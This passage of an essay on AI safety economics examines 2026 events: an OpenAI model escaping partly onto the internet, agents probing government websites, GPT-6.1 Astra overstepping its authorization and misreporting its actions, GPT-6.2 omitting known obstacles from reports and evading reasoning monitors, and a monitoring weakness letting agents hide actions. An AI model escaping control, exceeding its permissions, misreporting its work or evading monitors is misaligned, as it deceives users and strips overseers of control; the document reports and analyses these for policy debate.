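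The comparison is limited because OpenAI measured the 48% without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, so customers presumably saw far fewer oversteps. This weakens market discipline, because a seller can satisfy customers by adding safeguards around a model without removing the model's tendency to overstep. A score of zero also doesn't mean that oversteps never happen. If a model passes 300 trials without one, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 oversteps in a million equally difficult tasks.

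### Eleven days in September

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration mistake and got partly onto the internet. OpenAI responded by halting the training of its strongest models. On Friday, September 25, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision to pause came hours later.

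OpenAI says it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause would then have started on September 20, five days before the disclosure, so the headlines about government websites could not have caused it. Customers could not have caused it either, because they couldn't know what happened in a training run. The staff's own judgment is the most likely explanation, though the dates come from a company statement made a month later.

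Outside pressure was already strong, however. Condon describes lawmakers and experts demanding that AI companies slow down. In August, Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models. A company that expects such a law has a reason to show that it can stop on its own. But the federal government wasn't forcing OpenAI to stop, and President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

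Before resuming, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and cut off internet access for training. Two safety organizations that had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Customers would have had little chance of noticing actions that OpenAI's own monitors could have missed.

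### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI said on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on keeping within its scope and authorization, or on how it reported its work to users. Rai, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions.

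Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the same model was better at finishing complex tasks, but could keep going without asking permission or use outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, so it resembled the pushy agent in the example, and it was also less candid about what it had done. Customers would have noticed the extra finished tasks before these faults.

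GPT-6.1's faults also show that the earlier repair was fragile. Weeks after OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's perfect score for staying in scope, the next version of the model had trouble with scope.

OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a release that would have followed soon after its developer conference. This is the strongest case in the 2026 record of a company acting on a fault before customers could see it. Business customers would eventually have hated the faults, so OpenAI may have been protecting future sales, which would support the market thesis. Staff conviction explains the decision equally well. The public evidence for either motive comes mainly from Jain.

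Publicity may have played a part too. The announcement came three days after the disclosure about government websites and a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump. But the *Journal* broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the timing. None of the accounts says that a regulator asked for the decision.

Jain also said that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it releases to users. If the bar for internal models is lower, commercial incentives would explain the difference, because no customers use unreleased models. But the incidents in July and September involved models in testing or training.

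### What OpenAI released instead

On November 17, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better professional documents, coding and computer use at lower cost. The company said Astra had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the price. The release came days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition between the two companies for business customers.

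OpenAI reported in its safety report that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the passage in his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The fault matters for the work that OpenAI is advertising. If an agent building a financial model fails to open one subsidiary's accounts and fills the gap with last year's figures without mentioning it, the spreadsheet will look finished, and the customer may not find out until the next audit, if ever.

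OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, and GPT-6.2 has a fault of the same general kind. It is unclear whether OpenAI lowered its standard between the two models, because the fault in GPT-6.2 may be much milder and the company says it has strengthened its safeguards. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same reporting test to tell. OpenAI did disclose the fault, in a section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) headed "Blocker Deception", although doing so does not help sales.

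The safety report contains stronger evidence against the carry-over premise. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its score is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he thinks OpenAI is losing ground if a new model's scores are no better than its predecessor's. He accepts that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

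### Slowing down alone

Even Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, loosened its promises in February 2026. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises for increasingly dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

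Like the prospectus, this is evidence against the market thesis, because a promise to pause would have been an asset if customers paid enough for caution. The company can reply that if the most careful developer stops while the others continue, less careful companies will build the most advanced models. That may be true, but in saying so the company concedes that market penalties aren't enough to stop the less careful companies.

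In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down and submit its models to outside evaluation, and Altman endorsed the idea. Their companies compete for the same customers, and either company could have slowed down for longer on its own. An industry-wide slowdown would also benefit both companies by making it harder for smaller rivals to catch up.

Others saw no need to slow down. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said AI companies should manage the safety risks themselves, which is close to the market thesis. Opponents of a slowdown also argued that restrictions would let China move ahead.

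OpenAI did slow down alone in 2026, but its September pause lasted only 11 days. A simple model explains why a company acting in its own interest might choose a short pause. Suppose a pause makes a serious incident less likely by p, the incident would cost the company L, and each week of pausing costs it c in lost profit. The longest pause worth its while is

w = p × L / c

Suppose a pause would cut the chance of an incident by 10 percentage points, the incident would cost the company $2 billion, and each week of pausing would cost it $100 million. The company would pause for up to two weeks. If the incident would also cost other people $18 billion, a pause of up to 20 weeks would be worthwhile overall. Liability for harm to outsiders would raise the company's loss from an incident. An agreement among competitors to pause at the same time would lower the weekly cost of pausing, because customers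 would have no faster-moving rival to switch to.
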